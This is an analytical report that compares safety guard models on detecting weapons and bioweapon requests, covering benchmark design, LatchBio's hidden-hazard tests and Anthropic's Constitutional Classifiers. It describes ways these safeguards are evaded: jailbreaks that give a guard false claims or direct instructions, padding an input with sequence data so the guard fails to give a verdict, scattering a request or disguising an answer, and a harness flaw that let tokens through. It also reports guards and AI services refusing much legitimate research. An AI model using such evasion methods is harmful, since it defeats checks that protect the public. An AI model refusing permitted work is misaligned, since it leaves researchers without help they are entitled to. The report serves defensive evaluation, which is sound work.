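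### What each guard treats as a weapons violation

The table compares the weapons categories in the developers' own documents.

| Guard | Category that covers weapons | Lists CBRN weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Indiscriminate weapons (S9) | Yes, all four types |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Guns and illegal weapons | Not in the heading |
| Shieldstral (training categories) | Guns and illegal weapons; indiscriminate weapons | Only through the general term "indiscriminate" |
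| gpt-oss-safeguard | None | Only if the deployer's policy does |

Meta defines S9 as content that enables the creation of weapons of mass destruction. It gives one example each of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: nerve gas, anthrax, salted bombs (which spread extra radioactive fallout) and atomic warheads. The category also includes high-yield explosives such as cluster munitions, so it is somewhat wider than CBRN. Unlicensed firearms come under non-violent crimes (S2), and terrorism under violent crimes (S1).

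Meta's documents differ in how they define the weapons category, S9. The prompt template covers only content that enables the creation of such weapons, while the text in NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* also covers responses that encourage or endorse creating them. Neither version mentions acquiring, transporting or releasing an existing weapon. The classifier would probably label a question about releasing one as a violent crime, so a deployer who blocks everything labelled unsafe should still catch it, but a deployer who acts only on S9 might miss it.

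Meta adapted these categories from an existing list. According to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, the 13 categories of that smaller, earlier guard come from a hazard list by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 adds a category for code interpreter abuse.

NVIDIA's guards use a different list of categories. In *llama 3 1 nemotron safety guard 8b v3*, the sample request, in Hindi, comes from someone who wants an AK-47 for self-defence, and the guard labels it unsafe under "guns and illegal weapons". NVIDIA says Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety uses the same list. A request for help with a nerve agent might fall under "guns and illegal weapons" or a general category such as "Illegal Activity". The guard could still block the request, but the deployer could not tell from either label whether the user had asked about a rifle or a chemical weapon.

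Deployers can give Nemotron 3.5 their own policy instead. NVIDIA's sample policy covers weapons in one line, which forbids instructions on "violence, self-harm, drugs, or weapons". A deployer who copied it would be relying on the guard to classify a pathogen as a weapon.

Mistral combined 11 existing category lists for Shieldstral. Its weapons categories have the same names as NVIDIA's and Meta's, so the guard has seen training examples of both guns and indiscriminate weapons, but a deployer who never asks the guard to check for weapons gets no benefit from that part of the training.

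gpt-oss-safeguard has no categories of its own. A deployer could paste in Meta's definition of S9, but at about 50 words it is much shorter than OpenAI recommends, and it gives no examples of permitted content. The deployer would have to decide, for instance, whether to allow questions about the history of chemical warfare or the treatment of nerve-agent poisoning. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company adds that it trained the guard without any additional biological data. When the guard applies a policy on pathogens, it therefore has to rely mainly on the biology that the underlying gpt-oss model had already learned.

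Other guards have fewer or broader categories. Harsh and colleagues count four categories for ShieldGemma and 13 for WildGuard, and describe Granite Guardian's as custom. Qwen3Guard has nine, and its developers wrote training prompts about explosives. A guard with only four categories is likely to include weapons in a broader category, as Microsoft's default filter does by placing them under violence. This does not necessarily make detection worse, but the deployer cannot set a stricter threshold for CBRN weapons than for everything else in that category.

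### Mistral's test on weapons of mass destruction

Mistral's team built its test to find out whether guards can apply unfamiliar policies, and weapons are a small part of it. The test has 52 detailed categories arranged in pairs. One pair consists of "Conventional Weapons" and "WMDs", short for weapons of mass destruction. According to *Shieldstral*, the team produced the test items in four steps:

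1. A language model receives a harmless text. In an example from another category, this is a question about whether people can control gravity with their minds.
2. The model writes two unsafe versions. For the weapons pair, one would be about weapons of mass destruction and the other only about conventional weapons. The instructions forbid any term related to the first subject in the second version.
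3. Another language model checks the labels, and the team discards texts that fail.
4. The guard receives both versions with the same question, which asks about weapons of mass destruction. It should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

Both versions are unsafe, so a guard that only separates safe from unsafe text should flag both. It would then get half the items wrong despite recognising every dangerous text.

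The table gives each F1 score and the range of recall compatible with it, assuming equal numbers of both kinds of text. The lower figure assumes that the guard flagged none of the conventional-weapons texts, and the upper figure assumes that it flagged as many as the score allows.

| Guard | Designed for custom policies | F1 on "WMDs" | Possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Yes | 96.6% | 93–100% |
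| ShieldGemma 9B | Yes | 95.4% | 91–100% |
| Shieldstral | Yes | 93.6% | 88–100% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Yes | 89.4% | 81–100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | No | 67.8% | 51–100% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | No | 65.5% | 49–97% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 64.9% | Average of two modes |
| OmniGuard | No | 53.4% | 36–73% |
| WildGuard | No | 45.1% | 29–58% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | No | 36.0% | 22–44% |

The four guards designed for custom policies take the top four places, and the lowest of them scores over 21 points higher than Llama Guard 4. This clear split suggests that the test mainly measures whether a guard can answer the specific question it is given. ShieldGemma is the clearest case, because it does badly on most of the general safety benchmarks that Mistral used.

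### What the middling scores mean

Let r be recall and f the share of conventional-weapons texts that the guard flags. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, the score is:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

A guard that flags everything has r = 1 and f = 1, so it scores 66.7%. Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard 8B and Qwen3Guard all score within two points of this. Llama Guard 4's score of 67.8% would fit a guard that caught every text about weapons of mass destruction and flagged 95% of those about conventional weapons, or one that caught 51% of the first kind and flagged none of the second. The first guard would suit a deployer who wants to block both kinds, but the second would not.

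However, the numbers may not have been equal. The team discarded texts that failed the check, and the paper does not report how many of each kind remained. The team made the validation set by the same method, and about 62% of its items must have been matching texts, because an untrained model that never answered "yes" was right on 37.8% of them. If the mix was the same here, a guard that flags everything would score about 77%, and Llama Guard 4's score would mean that it missed at least 17% of the texts about weapons of mass destruction.

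Guards with a fixed taxonomy normally return a verdict on the text as a whole, and the paper also does not explain how the team turned that verdict into an answer to a specific question. For Qwen3Guard, the team averaged the strict and loose modes, which suggests that the team used its ordinary verdict.

But some of the other scores are hard to explain as the result of ordinary verdicts. Llama Guard 4 scores 0.0% on kidnapping, meaning it correctly flagged none of the kidnapping texts. Meta's policy for the guard lists kidnapping among violent crimes, so it would be surprising if a guard trained on that policy labelled every such text as safe.

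Llama Guard 4 scores 79.5% on conventional weapons and 67.8% on weapons of mass destruction, but only 36.9% on the broader category that contains both. If the classes were balanced, it caught at least half of the texts in each specific category but at most 45% in the broader one. The gap may reflect different texts, but more likely the guard's answers depended on how the team presented the question.

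WildGuard's result raises the same doubt. It flagged all 257 HarmBench and StrongREJECT prompts that Harsh and colleagues used, but its score on "WMDs" implies that it caught at most 58% of the matching texts if the classes were balanced. The team may have put the test question into WildGuard's prompt, but WildGuard was trained on a fixed task and could not use the question properly. Or the rewritten texts may often be statements, while WildGuard is better at judging requests.

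The low scores are therefore weak evidence that these guards miss weapons requests. But they do show that fixed-taxonomy guards, at least as Mistral used them, are a poor choice for a deployer who wants to treat some kinds of weapon differently from others. Testers could get a more useful result for Llama Guard 4 by running it with Meta's category list and counting only verdicts that include S9. That would also test whether the guard can distinguish requests about nerve agents from requests about unlicensed firearms, since Meta puts them in different categories.

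### How much the high scores show

The top scores are easier to interpret. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, gpt-oss-safeguard must have caught at least 93% of the texts about weapons of mass destruction and flagged no more than about 7% of those about conventional weapons. Shieldstral must have caught at least 88% of the former and flagged no more than about 14% of the latter. Both can evidently use a question about weapons of mass destruction to tell the two kinds of text apart.

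But the task may have been easy. The language model had to keep every term related to weapons of mass destruction out of the non-matching texts. If the matching texts mostly name a weapon, a simple list of words such as "anthrax" and "nerve gas" could separate the two groups fairly well. Mistral did not include a word list in its comparison, so it is hard to know how much the guards improve on one.

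The test also contains no harmless texts on the same subjects. A guard could score 100% and still block a student who asks why armies used chlorine in the First World War, or an engineer who asks how much of it to add to drinking water. A deployer needs to know how often this happens, because people will switch off a guard that blocks many such questions. A better test would add harmless questions about pathogens, toxins and nuclear physics to the conventional-weapons texts, and report the false-positive rate for each group.

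Small differences between the top guards are probably not meaningful. The paper does not give the number of texts in each category, and it omits the scores for one category elsewhere in the test because that category had only one item. If "WMDs" had 100 matching texts, for example, three more misses would lower a guard's recall by 3 points, as much as the gap in F1 between gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral.

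The guards also ran under different conditions. Mistral set gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron 3.5 to high reasoning effort, so deployers who use a lower setting to save money may get worse results. Shieldstral had the advantage of training that included a category for indiscriminate weapons. The team argues that the test categories differ from the training ones in name and scope, but the policy on weapons of mass destruction still closely resembled part of that training. This weakens the result as evidence of adaptability, though that may not matter to a deployer who only wants to detect weapons.

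### Other tests of plain requests

HarmBench's prompts are closer to what a chatbot's users might type. The table compares the F1 scores that *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports on them with those on "WMDs".

| Guard | HarmBench prompts | "WMDs" |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 97.9% | 67.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 96.1% | 89.4% |
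| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94.5% | 96.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 95.4% |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 score far higher on HarmBench because it has no harmless or merely different items to separate from the hazardous ones. This supports the view that their middling scores on "WMDs" came from the design of that test. But the HarmBench scores are averages over many kinds of harm, and Mistral does not report the weapons requests separately. A guard could miss several of them and still average in the high nineties.

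ShieldGemma shows the opposite pattern. Since every HarmBench prompt is hazardous, a score of 50.2% means it flagged only about a third of them. It did much better on "WMDs", perhaps because it received a specific question there instead of its own broad categories. If so, a deployer might gain more from asking a guard directly about CBRN weapons than from switching to another guard. A simple test would be to give ShieldGemma the same weapons requests under its default policy and under a specific one.

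The comparison by Harsh and colleagues cannot fill the gap because its eight categories leave out CBRN weapons. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard-Qwen, has better harmless items but also concentrates on other subjects. It tested 19 guards on over 100,000 items. To build the benchmark, the researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from companies, regulators and professional bodies, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models with weak safety training write texts that break each rule. They then had a model turn each unsafe text into a safe one on the same topic, which is the kind of harmless item that Mistral's weapons test lacks.

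The benchmark covers eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity, but neither biology nor chemistry. Its results still show how much a guard's recall depends on the subject. The table gives recall in three areas: social media platforms such as Instagram and X, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and cybersecurity.

| Guard | Messaging | GDPR | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 3% | 76% |
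| WildGuard | 85% | 90% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% | 5% | 52% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Amazon's Bedrock guardrail | 28% | 36% | 80% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0.3% | 2% |

Llama Guard 4 caught three quarters of the cybersecurity violations but almost none of those involving GDPR. The first figure gave no indication of the second, so a good result on violence or hacking is weak evidence that a guard will detect a request about a pathogen. Microsoft's filter did worst of the six, but most of these items fell outside the harms it mainly screens for, so it might do better on weapons.

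High recall also came with false positives. WildGuard's F1 on GDPR was only 66%, which implies that about half of what it flagged there was harmless. Overall, however, Kang and colleagues found that guards tend to miss unsafe content rather than flag harmless content. Two members of the team work at Virtue AI, which sells its own guard that was not among the 19.

### What plain wording can show about novices

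People without training are more likely than experts to name the weapon they want, so plainly worded tests resemble their first questions fairly well. A guard that misses a direct request for help with nerve gas is unlikely to recognise a subtler one, so failing a plain test is a good reason to reject the guard. Passing is less informative because it only shows that the guard can handle the easiest cases.

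Even for plainly worded requests, the benefit of a guard depends on the main model. If the main model already refuses almost every direct request for a weapon, the guard can block few additional ones. The guard helps more when the model's refusals are weak, as they were in DeepSeek-R1, or when someone has removed them. To measure what a guard adds against weapons misuse, testers would need to run it only on the requests that a particular main model answers.

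A novice's later questions may be harder to recognise than the first. Someone who has chosen a pathogen but lacks laboratory skills might ask about equipment, sterile technique or a failed experiment without naming a weapon, and a biology student could ask the same questions for a legitimate reason. A guard that checks only the latest message cannot connect these questions with the earlier request. Kang and colleagues found that guards work more reliably on conversations than on single requests, but the user's intent gradually became clear in the conversations they tested, and a careful novice might never reveal it.

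Novices can also disguise a request without scientific knowledge by copying a published jailbreak. Kang and colleagues tested three kinds: false claims that the guard's categories have changed, unrelated reasoning tasks that distract the guard, and direct instructions to the guard. They then used software to refine the attacks, and most guards remained vulnerable. The guards resisted better when the underlying risk was severe. This is mildly encouraging for weapons, but the benchmark had no weapons domain to confirm it.

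Tests of this kind also don't show who is asking. Most people who ask bluntly about anthrax are presumably curious, studying or writing a novel, and their wording will rarely distinguish them from an attacker. A count of blocked requests therefore measures how often users raise a subject, and a deployer should not treat it as a count of attacks prevented.

Developers who run novice trials could provide much better evidence. For instance, if the developer of Beam kept the messages from its novice trial, it could run several guards over them in order and record the first message each guard flagged. A guard that flagged only the opening question would stop a novice who gave up at once, but not one who rephrased the question and carried on.

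## Detection of expert biological tasks that hide their hazard

A trained biologist's request for help with a weapon can look like ordinary laboratory work, with the hazard visible only in an attached file of genetic data. In August 2026 LatchBio, a company that serves biology researchers, tested six guard models on such tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the concealed threats but refused 55% of the legitimate research. At least four of the other five missed two thirds or more of the threats.

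### How LatchBio set up the test

Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August without any biosecurity results, and LatchBio ran the test a few days later. The company already had a benchmark for AI agents, which can open files and run programs. This benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, contains red-team tasks that look like real research but conceal a hazard, and routine tasks that specialists adapted from published studies.

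LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested guard models on 33 red-team tasks and 40 routine ones. The red-team tasks involved potentially harmful genetic constructs, disguised pathogen genomes, and ways around DNA suppliers' order checks. Guards cannot open files, so LatchBio pasted the contents of each data file into the prompt. Each guard judged each task three times, and the majority verdict counted.

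Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard need the deployer to supply a policy, so LatchBio wrote a 55-word one. It prohibits meaningful uplift towards biological weapons or dangerous pathogens and toxins, including help concealing what a hazardous construct is. It permits general, educational or defensive biology "that provides no such uplift". Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Nemotron used their own categories.

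### Results for the six guards

The table gives the results for five of the guards. WildGuard's recall follows from LatchBio's statement that WildGuard tied with Shieldstral's best threshold. LatchBio reports that Qwen3Guard refused 14 of the 40 routine tasks.

| Guard | Threats caught | Routine tasks refused | Correct out of 73 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 43 | 60% |
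| WildGuard | 33% | 28% | 40 | 53% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | 38 | 48% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | 37 | 48% |
| Shieldstral, most accurate threshold | 0% | 0% | 40 | 50% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold tested | 24% | Over 50% | At most 27 | At most 36% |

A guard that let everything through would be right on 40 tasks, as many as WildGuard and only three fewer than Llama Guard 4. If one in 1,000 laboratory requests hid a hazard and Llama Guard 4 performed as it did on these tasks, it would block about 725 legitimate requests for every hazardous one it caught.

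That figure is probably too pessimistic for biology in general, because LatchBio's routine tasks don't represent everyday work. Many involve dangerous pathogens and contain words that a filter is likely to flag, while the specialists who wrote the red-team tasks tried to avoid such words. The benchmark is therefore designed so that a guard that reacts only to vocabulary would do worse than chance. This is still reasonable, since a careful expert would avoid the same words.

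Shieldstral came close to that pattern. Its average score was 0.005 on the threats and 0.072 on the routine tasks. An average that low over 33 threats means that none scored above about 0.18, so the guard would have let all of them through at Mistral's usual threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold did not help, because the threats tended to score lower than the routine tasks, with a ranking AUC of 0.41, somewhat below chance.

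### Disease names and wrong categories

Nearly all the routine tasks that most guards refused name a disease. Five of the six guards refused a set of genetic tools for Salmonella, a gene drive against malaria (a genetic change designed to spread through wild mosquitoes), a mouse model of multiple sclerosis and a study of how a meningitis virus binds. Four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. Multiple sclerosis is not infectious, so a guard that interpreted the task correctly would have found no pathogen in it.

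LatchBio suggests that the guards associate these names with outbreaks because the words appear together in their training data. This is plausible, but the company did not test it. A tester could replace only the word "Salmonella" with the name of a harmless laboratory bacterium and see whether the verdict changes. Disease names also cannot be the whole explanation, since Llama Guard 4 let through the Salmonella request that Shieldstral scored highest.

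The categories that the guards assigned are further evidence that they did not interpret the tasks correctly. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria gene drive as sexual content and an analysis of influenza's family tree as a jailbreak. Llama Guard 4 labelled the Ebola test as code interpreter abuse.

Llama Guard 4 applied S9, its category for indiscriminate weapons, 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to threats. These numbers almost certainly count individual runs, since the guard refused only 22 routine tasks. If so, with three runs per task, S9 appeared in about 28% of the runs on legitimate research and 3% of the runs on threats. The tasks that triggered it included work on vaccines against Ebola and mpox.

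Llama Guard 4 labelled most of the threats it caught as S14, the category for code interpreter abuse. LatchBio thinks the guard was reacting to scripts and sequence files in the prompt. A deployer who blocks everything labelled unsafe would still have stopped those threats, but one who acts only on S9 would have stopped almost none while blocking over a quarter of the legitimate work. The 76% could fall sharply if an attacker described the same task without pasting code or data.

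### Reasoning that accepts the cover story

gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, so LatchBio could examine how it reached its verdicts. The guard evidently used the policy. It cited the policy in 72–82% of runs and mentioned dual use, meaning that the same work can serve good or harmful ends, in 68–81%. But in 84% of the runs on threats, the reasoning described the task as benign or legitimate.

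One task was described as crop improvement, but the details of the attached construct pointed to a harmful purpose. The guard's reasoning repeated the stated purpose and described the work as normal and educational, without examining the construct. The policy did not help because the guard applied it to the description of the work rather than the work itself.

The guard made the opposite mistake on the malaria gene drive. It correctly classed the purpose as defensive, but applied the policy's rule that defensive work is permitted only if it provides no uplift. It refused the request because a specific engineering design would provide uplift. This is a defensible reading of LatchBio's policy, but that policy was much shorter than OpenAI recommends and gave no examples. A fuller policy could have stated that work on disease control is allowed, so some refusals of legitimate research may be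 due to faults in the policy.

LatchBio also compared the length of the guard's reasoning. On threats, the median was 343 words when the guard was right and 141 when it was wrong. On routine tasks, it was 202 words when the guard was right and 321 when it was wrong. In both groups, the median was higher when the guard flagged the task. LatchBio infers that more reasoning helps the guard find hidden threats but gives it time to misjudge legitimate work. A simpler explanation is that the guard may write more whenever it finds a violation, perhaps because it has to explain which part of the policy applies, so the figures do not show that longer reasoning makes it more accurate.

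### Breakdown on sequence data

Genetic data consist of long strings of a few repeated letters, which are very different from the conversations developers use to train guards. WildGuard sometimes failed to give a verdict when it received such data. It normally states whether a request is harmful, but on some tasks it instead repeated a meaningless line or produced invented genetic sequence. Language models can fall into repetitive loops because each repetition makes another more likely. LatchBio did not see this failure in the other five guards.

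If the deployer's code treats a missing verdict as safe, an attacker could cause a breakdown deliberately by adding enough sequence data.

Shieldstral did not break down in this way, but many of LatchBio's red-team tasks were long, obfuscated or both, and Mistral had already advised caution with such inputs in *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. Still, a deployer who serves biologists would often receive long sequence files.

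### How strong the evidence is

The test is small, with only 33 threats. Running each task three times evens out random variation in a guard's answers but does not add new tasks. Llama Guard 4's recall is 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 87%, and gpt-oss-safeguard's is 24%, with an interval of about 13% to 41%. These intervals do not overlap, so Llama Guard 4 clearly flags more threats.

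It is unclear whether Llama Guard 4 can tell threats from research. It flagged 76% of threats and 55% of routine tasks, a difference of 21 points with an interval from about zero to 42. The data also don't establish that Shieldstral reliably ranks tasks backwards, because the interval for its AUC is roughly 0.28 to 0.54, which includes the 0.5 expected from random scores. They do support the conclusion that Shieldstral was useless on these tasks.

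Two of LatchBio's headline figures are also inconsistent with its other results. It gives Nemotron an accuracy of about 28%, the lowest of the six guards. But Nemotron caught 9% of threats and accepted 88% of routine tasks, so it was right on about 38 of 73 tasks, or 52%. LatchBio also gives Shieldstral an accuracy of 0% at its worst threshold. A guard can score 0% only by refusing every routine task and passing every threat, but LatchBio reports that Shieldstral caught 24% of threats at its strictest threshold. The recall and refusal rates are therefore better to cite than the accuracy ranking.

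LatchBio's specialists wrote the tasks for agents with tools, which may matter more than the sample size. An agent can identify an unlabelled genome by comparing it with a database, but a guard has to recognise it from the sequence alone. LatchBio did not ask human experts to judge the same prompts without tools, so it is unknown how many of the 33 hazards anyone could have found that way. Some of the misses may be due more to the limits of reading a prompt without tools than to flaws in the guards.

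Research on sequences suggests that this limit is real. In *BioFirewall* (2026), five language models judged 100 sequences that stood in for toxins and 100 harmless ones, and all did far worse than a classifier trained on protein sequences. On a larger set, that classifier caught 72% of the hazardous sequences (with a wide interval of 43% to 89%) and flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. *BioFirewall* proposes this classifier as part of its own screening system, so the comparison is not neutral.

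LatchBio also tested the guards only on inputs. A main model working on a disguised genome might name the organism in its answer, and a guard that checked the answer could use that name to recognize the hazard. Many deployers check both inputs and answers, so their systems could do better than these figures suggest. Checking answers would help less if they were mostly sequence data.

The test settings may have put some guards at a disadvantage. Shieldstral was given only the question "Should this content be refused on biosecurity grounds?", which asks for a decision, while the questions in Mistral's examples are about what the content does. A question about whether the document describes the engineering of a dangerous pathogen might have worked better. LatchBio ran the Nemotron guard on its standard categories, but if that guard was Nemotron 3.5, it could also have been given a written biosecurity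 policy. LatchBio acknowledges that some of the guards were not trained for such tasks, but argues that biological weapons are too central a risk to leave out.

### LatchBio's interests and the nearest independent test

LatchBio published the results on its company blog and has commercial interests in the subject. Its customers are researchers, and it has complained that frequent refusals disrupt their work. It also bought TwentyTwo, a start-up that it says builds systems to distinguish legitimate from dangerous biology. TwentyTwo's three founders helped write BioSecBench-Refusal and now lead Latch Biosecurity, which sells benchmarks, audits and red-team testing to AI developers. LatchBio therefore benefits if people believe that free guards fail and that careful testing is necessary. However, it published its policy, its method and enough numbers for readers to find its mistakes.

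As of early October 2026, no other team appeared to have repeated the test, and none of the guards' developers appeared to have responded to it. The nearest independent evidence is *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), from a team based mainly at Peking University. The team wrote 631 prompts that describe the biological effect of a known toxin and ask a model to design a protein with that effect. They placed two older guards in front of Llama 3.1 8B, which refused almost none of the prompts on its own.

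| Guard | Toxin prompts stopped | Harmless protein prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 84% | 11% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25% | 9% |

Llama Guard 3 separated the two groups far better in this test than Llama Guard 4 did in LatchBio's. The guards are different versions, but differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. The prompts here describe the protein's intended function in words and include no long data files. The harmless prompts were also easier to classify because they were requests for non-toxic proteins, while LatchBio's routine tasks often involved real pathogens. Llama Guard 3 evidently detects many biological hazards that a prompt describes, even without the word "weapon", but this test doesn't show whether it would detect a hazard that the prompt leaves out.

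ShieldGemma's score of 25% is surprisingly low given its high score on Mistral's texts about weapons of mass destruction. If Quan and colleagues ran it with its standard categories, the lack of a specific question about weapons could again explain much of the difference.

The team also found failures similar to those of gpt-oss-safeguard. The main model gpt-oss-120b refused only 2.7% of the toxin prompts. In some cases it raised the safety concern in its reasoning and then dismissed it. Five language models also judged the proteins that the tested models had designed. Specialised software classed some of these proteins as plausible toxins, and the best judge recognised only 17.5% of them. The software predicts toxicity from a protein's sequence, and nobody made the proteins to check, so an unknown share of the plausible toxins may be harmless.

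Together, the two studies suggest that an expert who openly describes a hazardous protein may be detected, at least by Llama Guard. An expert who gives an innocent reason and reveals the hazard only through the data is much less likely to be detected, or is flagged for reasons unrelated to the hazard.

### Closed services on the full benchmark

Systems that do not use open guards have the same weakness. Fourteen specialists wrote the full BioSecBench-Refusal, which has 61 routine tasks and 46 red-team tasks in fields such as virology, immunology and plant biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports results for 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. These systems, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of red-team tasks.

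Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the legitimate research than of the concealed threats. The two rates rose together across systems, with a correlation of 0.91, so stricter services blocked more of both. LatchBio concludes that the services respond to the surface wording of a request. Many of the refusals came from filters that the companies run before the model starts work. GPT-5.5's filter, for instance, blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

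Llama Guard 4 flagged 76% of the red-team tasks, a higher share than any of these services refused, and 55% of the routine tasks, a lower share than the strictest service refused. A deployer therefore could not solve the problem simply by switching from an open guard to a closed service. These results do not make Llama Guard 4 a better safeguard, though, because it judged a smaller selection of tasks and mostly cited the wrong category.

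Independent evidence also indicates that closed services refuse many biology questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two sets on human pathology and molecular biology.

LatchBio also tested agents in a role closer to that of a guard, asking them to decide whether each task should go ahead without doing it. GPT-5.5 and a Grok model from xAI themselves refused 14.5–19.6% of the red-team tasks, up slightly from 13% when they were asked to do the work. LatchBio calls these estimates preliminary because the companies' filters blocked so many tasks before they reached the models.

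A later model did much better. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (1 September 2026) reported that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and was the first system above 50% on both. According to LatchBio, which ran the test, nearly all of these refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the files. For example, Grok 4.6 detected when a file did not match the purpose given in the request, and it helped with work to neutralise a toxin but refused to redesign one.

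Grok 4.6's balanced accuracy works out to 62%, barely above Llama Guard 4's 60% on the smaller selection. But Grok 4.6's refusals depend on the content that makes the task dangerous, which an attacker could not remove without giving up the goal, while Llama Guard 4's seem to depend on features an attacker could remove, such as pasted code. The result also shows that agents can find at least some of the hidden hazards when they can inspect the files, which no guard in LatchBio's August test could do. Grok 4.6 still missed about two in five threats, and the earlier version that LatchBio had tested did significantly worse.

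### Hazards that the prompt names

Comparing tasks that hide their hazard with prompts that name it helps show whether detection fails because the hazard is concealed or because of a general difficulty with biology. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 main models 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The task stays the same across versions, but the target is first a human protein, then a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and then a toxin or a protein from one of the most strictly controlled organisms.

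The best model in this comparison, Grok 4.20, refused the most hazardous version 79 percentage points more often than the harmless one, so some models can respond strongly to a hazard named in the prompt. But even the most hazardous versions describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. A model may therefore score highly on *RefusalBench* by reacting to names, as guards did when they refused the Ebola test. Tuning a guard on such prompts alone could make it worse at LatchBio's tasks.

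Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for help making a biological agent more harmful, with no legitimate purpose. Three open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, each refused only 1 of 75 attempts, but NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, also open-weight, refused 89%. For the first three, a guard would be practically the only barrier even against openly harmful requests.

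A guard would then have to catch the requests that the main model answers, and these may be the hardest to catch. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested this on 105 harmful requests that a main model had answered. Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of them. Further training on harmful examples raised this to 99%, but the guard then also flagged 38% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced that to about 1%, and the guard still caught around 90% of the harmful requests.

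The retraining also increased false positives. The guard flagged 30% of the items in XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe, compared with under 2% before. A variant of the training reduced this to 13%. Training on pairs of dangerous and legitimate biology tasks might similarly make a guard react less to disease names and cover stories. Such training would be less likely to help with an unlabelled genome, which a guard has to identify before it can apply any policy.

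## Classifiers built for weapons hazards, and whether they could be released

Anthropic and OpenAI screen their services with classifiers designed to catch dangerous requests about weapons or biology. Anthropic has not released the weights of its classifiers. OpenAI also keeps its internal model private but has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a retrained version of its open gpt-oss models that takes the same approach. Both companies have described how their systems work, and Anthropic has also published detailed tests.

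### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. The team focused on these because a novice would need detailed answers to many questions and could not check whether the answers were right, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use.

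The system starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. The rules for chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals. The team used the constitution to produce training data in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes questions that cover the categories in the constitution.
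2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. The team varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.

The team also added harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false positives, then trained two classifiers on the combined data. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score passes a threshold.

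The best-known results come from two versions of Anthropic's classifiers. To test the first, a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten CBRN questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions did.

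The second version used smaller classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. These results come from automated tests, so the 3,000 hours of human effort are not evidence for this second version.

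One participant in the first test seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The team traced this to the surrounding software, which had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A deployer who connects a guard model to an open-weight model could easily make the same mistake, and might not have hundreds of testers to expose it.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. Such tricks also make the main model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. This difference suggests that attackers could find other tricks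 that reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This increased the computation required by half, so the team added a smaller classifier to first select the exchanges that needed the full check.

In the final version, a probe does this first check by applying a simple formula to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. In the team's example, the probe takes about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate model with 4 billion parameters. It monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

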